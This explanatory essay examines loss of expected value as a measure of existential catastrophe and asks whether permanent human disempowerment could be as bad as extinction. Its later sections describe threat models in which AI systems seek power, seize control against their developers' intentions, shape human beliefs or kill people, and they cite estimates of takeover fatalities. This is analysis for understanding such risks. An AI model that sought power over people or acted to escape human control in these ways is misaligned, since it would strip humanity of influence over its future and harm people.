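# Loss of expected value as the measure of existential catastrophe, and how it applies to human disempowerment

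## Why a catastrophe might be judged by what it does to the future

Some philosophers and risk researchers measure how bad a catastrophe is by how far it lowers the expected value of humanity's long-run future. Expected value is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probability. On this measure, an event that removes a large fraction of that value is an existential catastrophe, whether or not it kills anyone. The measure grew out of arguments about nuclear war, which focused on extinction, the premature end of humanity and of any descendants that matter morally in the same way. Writers on artificial intelligence now also apply it to disempowerment, humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. If that loss were permanent, it might be as bad as extinction on this measure, even with everyone still alive. This depends on assumptions about what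 makes a future good and how to weigh chances, and philosophers dispute nearly all of them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for judging catastrophes this way comes from the closing chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater", though he thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

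Parfit's reason was the amount of time left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit suggested compressing this possible history into a day, in which case everything so far has taken a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds if civilisation is 5,000 years old). A war that kills 99% of people is a horror, but it leaves tens of millions of survivors whose descendants could still have the rest of that history, all of which would be lost if the war killed everyone.

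The argument depends on those survivors recovering, which Parfit took for granted. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) describes a nuclear war after which a much smaller population lives on at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. She counts this as the same kind of disaster as extinction. If every war that killed 99% of people ended like that, most of the gap Parfit saw between such a war and extinction would close, because the survivors would have little of the good future that he thought their survival kept open. His comparison therefore depends on the future the survivors could still have, rather than on the bare fact that some people are left alive.

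Parfit expected agreement from two very different groups. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would say that destroying humanity greatly reduces the possible sum. He cited the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, for whom this would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Parfit argued that they should be appalled too, since the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. His example was ethics without religion, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. People who aren't utilitarians can therefore accept his conclusion if they think that future goods of some sort count and that there could be a great many of them.

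### Averaging over possible futures

Parfit compared outcomes as though we could know what each would lead to. In practice, a catastrophe changes the odds of different futures. A war may or may not lead to collapse, and a dictatorship may or may not fall. Expected value is the standard way to handle this uncertainty, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose extinction tomorrow has a value of 0, a long, flourishing future has a value of 100, and a long but stagnant future, in which people survive but never achieve much, has a value of 20. Suppose also that a government with total surveillance takes over the whole world without killing anybody, and that it will probably never fall.

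| Future | Value | Probability before the takeover | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and flourishing | 100 | 50% | 5% |
| Long but stagnant | 20 | 30% | 75% |
| Early extinction | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| **Expected value** | | **56** | **20** |

Before the takeover, the baseline expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 56. Afterwards it is 0.05 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 20. The takeover has removed 36 of the 56 points, or about 64% of the expected value of the future. Certain extinction would have removed all 56. On these numbers, a bloodless takeover that makes extinction no more likely is nearly two-thirds as bad as certain extinction.

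That result depends on two judgements, and a critic can reject either one and keep the other. The first is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others and by how much, which supplies the column of values. The second is the rule for combining those values with probabilities, which here means multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results.

The size of the loss depends on the values given to the outcomes. Someone who thinks a quiet, stagnant world is nearly as good as a flourishing one might give it 90 instead of 20. With the same probabilities, the takeover then lowers the expected value from 77 to 72.5, a loss of only about 6%. The loss also depends on the rule used to judge a situation. Even with the original values, a very cautious person might judge every situation by its worst possible outcome. That outcome is early extinction both before and after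 the takeover, so by this rule the takeover causes no loss, though few people would want to defend that conclusion.

Greaves keeps the two parts separate in the same way. She uses expected value because it is the orthodox choice in decision theory, and adds that readers who prefer another way of valuing uncertain prospects can substitute it throughout. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, split the argument into four questions. Three are about value:

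- whether it is important that people exist in the future;
- whether extra periods of flourishing add less and less;
- whether to discount benefits because they come later.

The fourth question is whether the rule of maximising expected value holds even in one-off gambles with low probabilities and very high stakes. Beckstead answered yes, no, no and yes, and thought that together these answers strongly suggest that reducing existential risk is the most urgent global priority. Someone who answers no to the question about future people may see little to lose. Many who hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, would respond this way. Someone who rejects only the last answer can agree that the loss would be immense but deny that a tiny chance of it should determine what to do.

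### From nuclear war to losing control

Parfit was writing during a public debate about nuclear weapons, and others had already made the central distinction. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell called extinction a "second death", in addition to the deaths of everyone alive. To separate the two, he imagined a substance that sterilises everyone on Earth but otherwise leaves them unharmed. No one would die any earlier, but within about a lifetime no one would be left. Schell's example implies that a catastrophe need not kill anyone, though it still ends in extinction.

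A year later, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. He and his colleagues had calculated that soot and dust from a large nuclear exchange would block sunlight and cause a long, severe cold, the "nuclear winter". Estimates of the immediate deaths in such a war ran from several hundred million to 1.1 billion, and some people had remarked that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse. Sagan thought this comparison left out future generations, who made up nearly all of the loss. If the population stayed level, people lived about 100 years and humanity lasted ten million years, a typical span for a successful species, some 500 trillion people were still to come. By that count, the stakes of extinction were a million times those of a war that killed hundreds of millions. Scientists still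 disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, but Sagan's estimate of the number of future people does not depend on its severity.

Schell and Sagan handled probability differently, and later writers followed Sagan in using finite numbers. Schell held that the stake in extinction was, humanly speaking, infinite, and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we should treat a mere possibility of extinction as though it were a certainty. This is a strong slogan for disarmament, but it doesn't help us compare dangers, because it makes a one-in-a-million risk as bad as an even chance. If the future has a finite value, halving the probability of extinction halves the expected loss, and we can ask which danger to work on first.

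The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* for a threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition extended the subject beyond extinction. Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs" and added three further classes, in most of which somebody survives. His examples included a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals, and a stable, repressive world government that realises only a small part of what was possible. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that utilitarians who care about total happiness and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the claim to many theories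 of value, on which even fairly small reductions in the risk have enormous expected value.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought these ideas to a wider public and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Parfit influenced this thinking throughout, and the Hear This Idea podcast episode *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* describes his writing as a motive for the modern movement. By the 2020s, lasting disempowerment had become a standard worry alongside extinction. A 2022 survey asked machine-learning specialists how likely AI was to cause either human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%.

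### What the measure is for

Loss of expected value can be used to decide which event in a chain was the existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), which proposed defining existential catastrophe this way, describes a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and makes rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the takeover the existential catastrophe, even though the eruption caused the extinction, because little expected value was left to lose by then.

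Researchers also use the measure to rank dangers, and the ranking can differ sharply from one based on deaths. A war that might kill billions can end up far down the list. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about one in a thousand, so he expected humanity to recover eventually from roughly 49 in 50 such wars. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at 10%, a hundred times the nuclear figure. These numbers are all personal judgements.

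Some critics find that result perverse. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar needlessly high, so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that calling a disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable or minor, and he drew the line between disasters humanity could recover from and those it could not. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a ranking exists to direct attention and money, and disasters ranked lower will tend to get less of both.

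The measure's most contested use is in choosing what to prevent. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says that when acting for the good of everyone impartially, we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, accepts the measure for the sake of argument but rejects the rule, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-run future rival avoiding existential catastrophe in expected value. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments don't need to appeal to the far future, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive would justify spending much more on prevention. Using Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an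 AI disaster within ten years at about 1%.

That seems right for the disasters they consider, but they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so their calculation would leave out a loss of control in which nobody died. Present people might pay something to avoid such a loss of control, since most of us dislike the thought of being ruled. But if it is comparable to extinction, that must be mostly because of its effect on future generations.

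People made a version of this comparison during the Cold War with the slogan "better red than dead". McMahan (1986), writing on the ethics of nuclear deterrence, thought the choice between Soviet rule and death too narrow, mainly because it ignored what a nuclear war would do to future generations. Considering them strengthened the case against risking extinction, since a conquered people still has descendants and conquerors do not last forever. The second reason does not apply if disempowerment is permanent. Disempowerment also leaves open who or what would be in charge. Greaves points out that replacing humans with other beings, including artificial intelligence, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided those beings had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. A future outside human control might be worth almost nothing or a great deal, and whether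 losing control is as bad as extinction depends on which is more likely.

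## Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

To judge whether losing control could be as bad as extinction, we need a definition of existential catastrophe that might cover both. Philosophers have proposed definitions based on extinction, lost potential, the value actually lost and the expected value lost. An asteroid that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe under all of these definitions. They differ on whether a dictatorship that will probably last forever is one too, and that case is closer to what people fear from permanent disempowerment.

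### Extinction and lost potential

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Greaves adds the word "premature", since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She also refers to intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth rather than to the human species, so that humanity evolving into something else does not count as extinction.

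Even with these repairs, the definition covers some cases it arguably shouldn't. Greaves notes that if AI systems without feelings replaced humanity and then created large numbers of flourishing creatures, humanity's extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. A bigger problem is that the definition misses disasters that ruin the future but leave people alive. Besides tyranny and collapse, she mentions climate change that permanently reduces the population the Earth can support but doesn't bring extinction any closer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do, because everyone understands it.

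Most writers have therefore followed Bostrom in defining existential catastrophe as a permanent and drastic loss of potential. He compared humanity to a single person, for whom life imprisonment belongs in the same class as death. Humanity could lose its potential without dying out through what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation, in which it develops technology close to the limits of what is feasible but irreversibly achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. He gives the example of a rich civilisation of non-conscious machines that have replaced us, with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

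In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These include a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord did not intend "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or of our successors.

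A definition that requires a permanent loss of potential is hard to apply when recovery is unlikely but still possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. Not counting this as an existential catastrophe would leave out exactly the kind of event we want to prevent. But if we do count it and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential wasn't permanent after all.

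In Greaves's version of this case, which she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, the chance of overthrowing the regime is about 1%. She uses it to test what "potential" could mean. If potential is the value of the best possible future, the takeover destroys none of it, because that future is still possible. Even extinction might destroy none, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was.

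Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. On this definition, the arrival of a global dictatorship would again destroy little potential, because the regime would soon end if the rulers and their enforcers all did the right thing. People fear such a regime because they don't expect everyone to act well. Its arrival makes good futures less likely. Greaves concludes that a workable notion of potential has to take these probabilities into account, and that it then amounts to expected value.

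### Judging by what actually happens

Another option is to define an existential catastrophe by its outcome rather than by probabilities, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is then a catastrophe only if it lasts. People who have just come under its rule can't know whether it will last, but they can say that it is very probably a catastrophe. We could still work to prevent such takeovers, because we can use probabilities to assess the risk of a catastrophe even if they aren't part of its definition.

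Greaves raises a stranger case, in which you help somebody across the road. Small acts like this affect who meets whom and when, and so who is later born. Through a long chain of such effects, your help leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. If only the actual loss matters, helping that person was an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but doesn't think it is clearly wrong. This conclusion gives you no reason to stop helping people, since refusing could just as easily have led to the same disaster.

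Requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, would exclude the road crossing. But it would also exclude a takeover in which nobody died, because nearly all the harm of an existential catastrophe comes later. A more promising requirement is that the harm follow from the event in a reasonably predictable way. Greaves thinks that anyone who accepts this requirement might as well define existential catastrophe by expected value.

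### An inequality for large losses

Greaves gives an exact form to the definition by expected value that Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

**E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))**

- E(now) is the baseline, the expected value of the future on the probabilities we start from.
- E(C) is the expected value once we suppose that C happens.
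- E(X) is the expected value once we suppose that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly.
- α (alpha) is the loss threshold, a large fraction below 1. Greaves says it could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

The left-hand side is the loss of expected value from the event. The bracket on the right is the loss that immediate, painless extinction would cause, which is how she defines the value of humanity's future.

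The bloodless takeover in the earlier example lowered expected value from 56 to 20, a loss of 36 points, on a scale where extinction was worth 0. This is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, which requires a loss of more than 28 points, but not if the threshold is 90%, which requires a loss of more than 50.4. Greaves is content to leave the threshold vague, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

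The definition includes a comparison with extinction because a scale of value has no natural zero. We could add 1,000 points to every outcome to represent happy aliens whom humanity will never meet. The takeover would then lower expected value from 1,056 to 1,020, a fall of only 3.4%. But extinction would lower it to 1,000, so the takeover still removes 36 of the 56 points that depend on humanity. The inequality assumes that the future is better than extinction. If it were worse, the right-hand side would be negative, and even an event that changes nothing would satisfy the inequality.

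This definition resolves the puzzle of the dictatorship with an escape hatch. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship is worth 2, and the dictatorship had a 20% chance of arising. The baseline expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 2 = 80.4. After the takeover, with a 1% chance of escape, expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The takeover has removed 96% of the baseline, so it is an existential catastrophe on either threshold, even though escape is still possible.

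Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that if the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. But on these numbers, expected value falls from 2.98 to 2, a loss of only a third, so the second event doesn't qualify. It passes even the 50% threshold only if life under the dictatorship is worth less than about 1. If it is worth 0.1, for example, expected value falls from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 91%. Their claim therefore holds for regimes that make life nearly worthless, but not for all that are merely very bad.

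A small chance of an enormous future can also account for most of the expected value. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord presented their definition online, one reader objected that losing such a chance would greatly reduce expected value, but doubted that it would be a catastrophe. For example, humanity might have a 1% chance of settling the galaxy, worth 10,000, and otherwise have a good future on Earth, worth 10. The expected value is 109.9. An event that rules out settling the galaxy lowers it to 10, a loss of 91%, even though everybody goes on to live well. Another participant replied that Bostrom had exactly this sort of case in mind.

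That is a fair account of Bostrom, but it won't reassure anyone who finds the result absurd. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that a civilisation could live happily on Earth until the sun dies and still count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo would rather ask separately how much life the future will contain and how good that life will be. The word "catastrophe" does sound wrong here, but anyone who accepts the value of 10,000 has to accept that the loss is large.

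### Which probabilities count

Expected value depends on probabilities, which could be subjective, evidential or objective. Subjective probabilities are how confident somebody actually is. Greaves points out that a bad day might make a person far more pessimistic about humanity without being an existential catastrophe. Evidential probabilities are how likely something is given the available evidence, or roughly how confident a rational person with that evidence would be. Bostrom uses a notion like this, on which an empty cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Objective probabilities, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads, don't depend on what anyone knows.

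Cotton-Barratt and Ord used objective probabilities in their definition so that learning bad news would not itself count as a catastrophe. If astronomers found a comet heading for Earth, the expected value of the future, judged by our evidence, would fall sharply that day, even though the comet was already on its way. One reader of their definition remarked that if the discovery were the catastrophe, we should avoid looking into existential risks at all. When asked what an objective probability was, one of the pair suggested something like an average of the opinions of many hypothetical observers. The questioner could not see how averaging opinions would produce anything objective.

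Physics doesn't provide the right chances either. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along, and no event ever lowers the future's expected value. Greaves suggests that the chances might come from a higher level of description. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", which seems sensible even if physics is deterministic. But biology, psychology and political science are all higher-level descriptions, and it isn't clear which should supply the chances. She therefore leans towards evidential probabilities, and so must deal with the problem of bad news in another way.

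Her test case is *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the inner circle knows this. If everyone then found out, most of us would say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that the discovery only revealed it.

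Whether the inequality gives that answer depends on how we calculate E(C). One method is conditioning, which treats the event as news. We keep only the possibilities in which the event happens and scale up their probabilities until they add to 1. Suppose that before the discovery, the evidence gives a 10% probability that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime means a future worth 2, and a regime that will fall means a future worth 100, so expected value is 90.2. Compelling evidence of permanence might raise that probability to 98%. Expected value would then fall to 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 2 = 3.96, a loss of about 96%, so under conditioning the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

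The other method, counterfactual imaging, is to work out what would follow if the event happened and everything before it stayed the same. The probability of each possibility in which people find no such evidence moves to the possibilities that would have resulted if they had found it. Finding evidence doesn't make a regime permanent, so a regime that was going to fall will still fall, and people will have been misled. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, expected value stays at 90.2, and the discovery causes no loss. If the discovery would make the resistance give up when it could have won, imaging would count that loss, because the discovery would have caused it.

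Newcomb's problem illustrates this distinction. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second. Leaving the second box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, while imaging favours taking both.

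Greaves prefers imaging, although she admits that one could reasonably accept conditioning's odd verdict. That verdict would not lead us to waste effort on preventing the discovery, since we can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

Imaging still has difficulty with catastrophes that we know have already happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since. In 2023, the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value, and the takeover seems not to count as a catastrophe. One solution Greaves offers is to use the probabilities from before the takeover. Whether something is an existential catastrophe then depends on the date from which we judge it.

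### Losses that end and sudden gains

The inequality does not require the loss to last. In Greaves's case *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. If the rest of the future is worth 100 and the torture −95, the torture removes 95% of the future's expected value.

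She thinks this case is unrealistic, and adds the word "permanent" to her preferred definition to keep attention on losses that affect the whole future. We can test for permanence by asking, for each later date, whether the event removes a large fraction of the expected value of the future from that date on. The sadist case fails this test for dates after 2200. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape passes it because, given the probabilities at the time of the takeover, the expected value of the future is low from every later date. A loss of expected value can therefore be permanent even if recovery is possible.

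Arepo thinks the concept of permanence is unnecessary. Most disasters that we call unrecoverable would keep humanity on Earth until it died out, so we could count them as premature extinction. Arepo concedes that this doesn't work for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its end. Permanent disempowerment could be another exception, if whatever replaced human control went on to settle other planets.

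If humanity escapes from the dictatorship, expected value jumps from 2.98 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity later escapes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe too. Greaves requires the gain to be at least comparable to the existing expected value, and lists the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI among possible future examples.

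The same actions can both seek eucatastrophes and avoid catastrophes. If a future worth 100 and a future worth 2 are equally likely, expected value is 51. The arrival of the good future would add 49 points and the arrival of the bad one would remove 49, and anything that makes the good future more likely makes the bad one less likely. As Greaves points out, this symmetry breaks down when one of the futures is almost certain. If the good future already has a probability of 99%, its arrival adds less than one point and is hardly a eucatastrophe. Likewise, the arrival of a bad future that was already almost certain is hardly a catastrophe.

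### When the bad future was already likely

The figures below illustrate how much this matters and don't come from any source. They use the same two futures, with extinction again worth 0.

| Probability of the bad future beforehand | Baseline | Points lost when it arrives | Share of the baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.4 | 78.4 | 98% |
| 50% | 51 | 49 | 96% |
| 80% | 21.6 | 19.6 | 91% |
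| 95% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 71% |
| 99% | 2.98 | 0.98 | 33% |

The bad future is equally bad in every row. With a threshold of 90%, its arrival doesn't count as an existential catastrophe if its probability beforehand was above about 82%. With a threshold of 50%, the cutoff is about 98%. So if a bad future was already bound to happen, its arrival can hardly be an existential catastrophe. This possibility may not be remote, since Arepo notes that on some assumptions the risk of early extinction is already high enough to make the expected value of our future low.

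The result is stranger if the doom is extinction. Suppose extinction has a probability of 99% and the good future 1%, so expected value is 1. A permanent dictatorship worth 2 then takes over and removes the danger. Expected value has doubled, so under the expected-value definition the dictatorship is an existential eucatastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition it is still an existential catastrophe, although he allows that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. His description seems closer to what most people would say.

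This dependence on the baseline may not be a defect, though. It is also why the takeover, and not the supervolcano, was the existential catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's earlier example. If a bad future is now 99% likely, an earlier event may have made it so, and we should look for the catastrophe there by judging from an earlier date, as with the dictatorship of 2010. If it was always 99% likely, we won't find an earlier catastrophe, but in that case humanity's future never had much expected value to lose.

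Looking for an earlier event doesn't help if the decline was gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that many smaller harms from AI could compound over time until they amount to an existential catastrophe. If ten successive events each remove 20% of the remaining expected value, together they remove 89%, but each is well below the 50% threshold. We can avoid this problem by treating the whole decline as a single event, or by comparing expected value at two dates, as Greaves does in the version of her definition that uses objective chances. But someone has to choose the first date, and choosing one halfway through the decline will make the loss look smaller.

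Measuring the loss against the best feasible future would avoid the problem of doomed worlds. If the best feasible future is worth 100, a future worth 2 falls 98% short of it, however likely it was. Bostrom's idea of a flawed realisation is roughly this kind of measure, since it compares what humanity achieves with what it could have achieved. However, if the bad future has a 95% chance and the best future has a 5% chance, the expected value is 6.9, which is already 93% short of the best before anything has happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also observe that, by this standard, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than about things that never happened.

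It is also hard to say which futures are feasible. A future worth 10,000 might have a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If we use it as the baseline, a future worth 100 falls 99% short and is a catastrophe. If we don't, we need a minimum probability for a future to count as feasible, and a tiny change in the odds around that minimum could change whether the future worth 100 is a catastrophe. This method avoids one awkward result but creates several others, and the expected-value baseline seems better, provided that people say what their baseline is.

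Whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe matters less for deciding what to do than it seems. Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk* that someone who maximises expected utility considers only an outcome's value and probability, and gives it no special weight for being a catastrophe. Two people might agree that permanent disempowerment would leave a future worth 2 instead of 100, while one thinks it 50% likely and the other 99%. If it happened, the first would have to call it an existential catastrophe and the second would not, on either threshold. But they would agree that making it one percentage point less likely raises expected value by 0.98 points.

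## What human disempowerment is, and the argument that it is as bad as extinction

The examples so far have assumed that losing control would leave a future worth very little. Whether that is true depends partly on what people would lose. "Disempowerment" could describe an employee who takes orders from a computer program, or a civilisation in which no human decision makes any difference. Only something close to the second case could plausibly be as bad as extinction.

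### Three ways of losing power

Philosophers distinguish having power over other people from having the power to do things. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, uses this distinction to define three forms of disempowerment that powerful AI might bring about:

- domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over humans;
- incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example to get food and shelter, make friends or do things they find meaningful;
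- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Power over somebody doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and it serves their interests. Bales counts power over people as domination only when it is illegitimate, and suggests that it may be illegitimate if whoever holds it could use it against those people's interests.

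People could suffer one of these losses without the others. If AI systems ran everything, made no demands on anyone, and kept every human healthy, rich and busy, nobody would be incapacitated, but humanity would be completely disenfranchised. Some philosophers would say that the AI systems also dominated people, because they could control anyone at any time. Others would say this only if the systems actually exercised that control. Conversely, an AI manager might bully a company's staff while elected human governments still set society's direction.

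The expected-value argument applies only to permanent disenfranchisement. Whoever shapes civilisation determines how many beings will live, what kind they will be and how well their lives will go, for as long as civilisation lasts. A century of incapacitation would be terrible for the billions who lived through it, but if humanity then recovered completely, the loss would be small compared with the value of a future that could last millions of years.

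Bales also describes a borderline case in which AI systems shape what humans want and believe. People would still make decisions, but they would choose what the AI systems preferred. Bales doesn't call this disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. The label makes little difference to the expected-value argument, because civilisation would develop in the same way as if the AI systems made the decisions themselves.

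### How humanity could lose its influence

Bales concentrates on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power. The usual argument for expecting a takeover starts from a broad notion of power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined power roughly as whatever is useful to many agents with different goals. Money is an example. An AI system whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire assistants or buy computing time, so it would have a reason to seek money even if nobody had told it to.

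AI systems that seek power won't necessarily get it, but Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons why they might. The systems might be far better than humans at useful tasks such as developing weapons or spreading misinformation. There might be very many of them, since software is easy to copy. And humans might hand them power voluntarily, as when an army gives AI control of its drones.

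Humanity could also lose its influence without AI systems seizing anything. Bales mentions that we might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or steer. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called the slow loss of human influence "gradual disempowerment", in a paper of that name. Humanity might not lose control on any particular day, so we would have to judge the decline as a whole.

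In a third scenario, a small group of people uses AI to seize power. Nearly everyone would be disempowered, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because some humans would still be shaping civilisation. Under his definition, humanity is disenfranchised only if no human has this influence, not even a single dictator. The definition therefore excludes the global dictatorships that Greaves and others use as examples of existential catastrophe.

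This difference doesn't affect how we calculate the loss. If a junta and a group of AI systems would each leave a future worth 2, the two takeovers are equally bad by the expected-value measure. But we might have reasons to think that one regime would leave a better future than the other, or would be more likely to end. A dictator is at least a conscious being who probably enjoys some of the things other humans enjoy, and dictators die and fall out with their supporters. One might therefore hope for more from a human dictatorship, although AI could help it last.

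### Disempowerment without extinction

Many discussions treat extinction and disempowerment together. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and counts extinction as one kind of disempowerment. This is reasonable, since people who don't exist can't influence anything. But humans could also lose all their influence and survive, and the argument that this would be as bad as extinction is only interesting if the two outcomes are considered separately.

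Disenfranchisement could still make extinction more likely. Bales points out that many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues. If AI systems that didn't care took over those decisions, humanity would lose that protection.

We can only guess how likely humans are to survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people in expectation and has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He defines a takeover as AI systems acting against their developers' intentions and seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where a group of humans controls the AI systems, and cases where the AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their promises. His figures therefore don't cover a human dictatorship or most forms of gradual disempowerment.

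Greenblatt thinks the biggest danger to survivors is industrial growth. AI systems expanding quickly might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and everyone would die unless the systems made an effort to save them. He estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth, so even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might be enough.

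He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least this slight wish at perhaps 85%. The wish might come from their training, or from a deal with some other party that cared about humans, such as an alien civilisation. He puts the chance that a slight wish wouldn't be enough at about 20%, for example because the systems were very impatient or racing each other. This gives a chance of about 70% that a slight wish exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After adjusting for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone.

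AI systems might also kill people to win or keep power, or because they wanted to. Greenblatt thinks these dangers add roughly ten percentage points to the chance of extinction, for a total of about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51% of the population, which he rounds to 50%.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes". The estimates depend heavily on whether AI systems would care about us at all. One reader accepted his reasoning but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover.

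Greenblatt thinks this disagreement should have little effect on what people do. He says that even if everyone survived a takeover, humans would be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good. This is a brief version of the expected-value argument, which needs several premises.

### What the argument assumes

The argument runs as follows:

1. If humans stay in charge, the future has a large positive expected value.
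2. If humanity loses control, it will almost certainly never regain it.
3. The future that follows is worth only a small share of the human-led future.
4. Lives that never begin because of the loss are part of the loss.
5. Expected value is the right way to weigh uncertain outcomes like these.
6. Our estimates of the values and probabilities are good enough to use.

If all this is true, permanent disempowerment removes nearly as much expected value as extinction does, and is nearly as bad.

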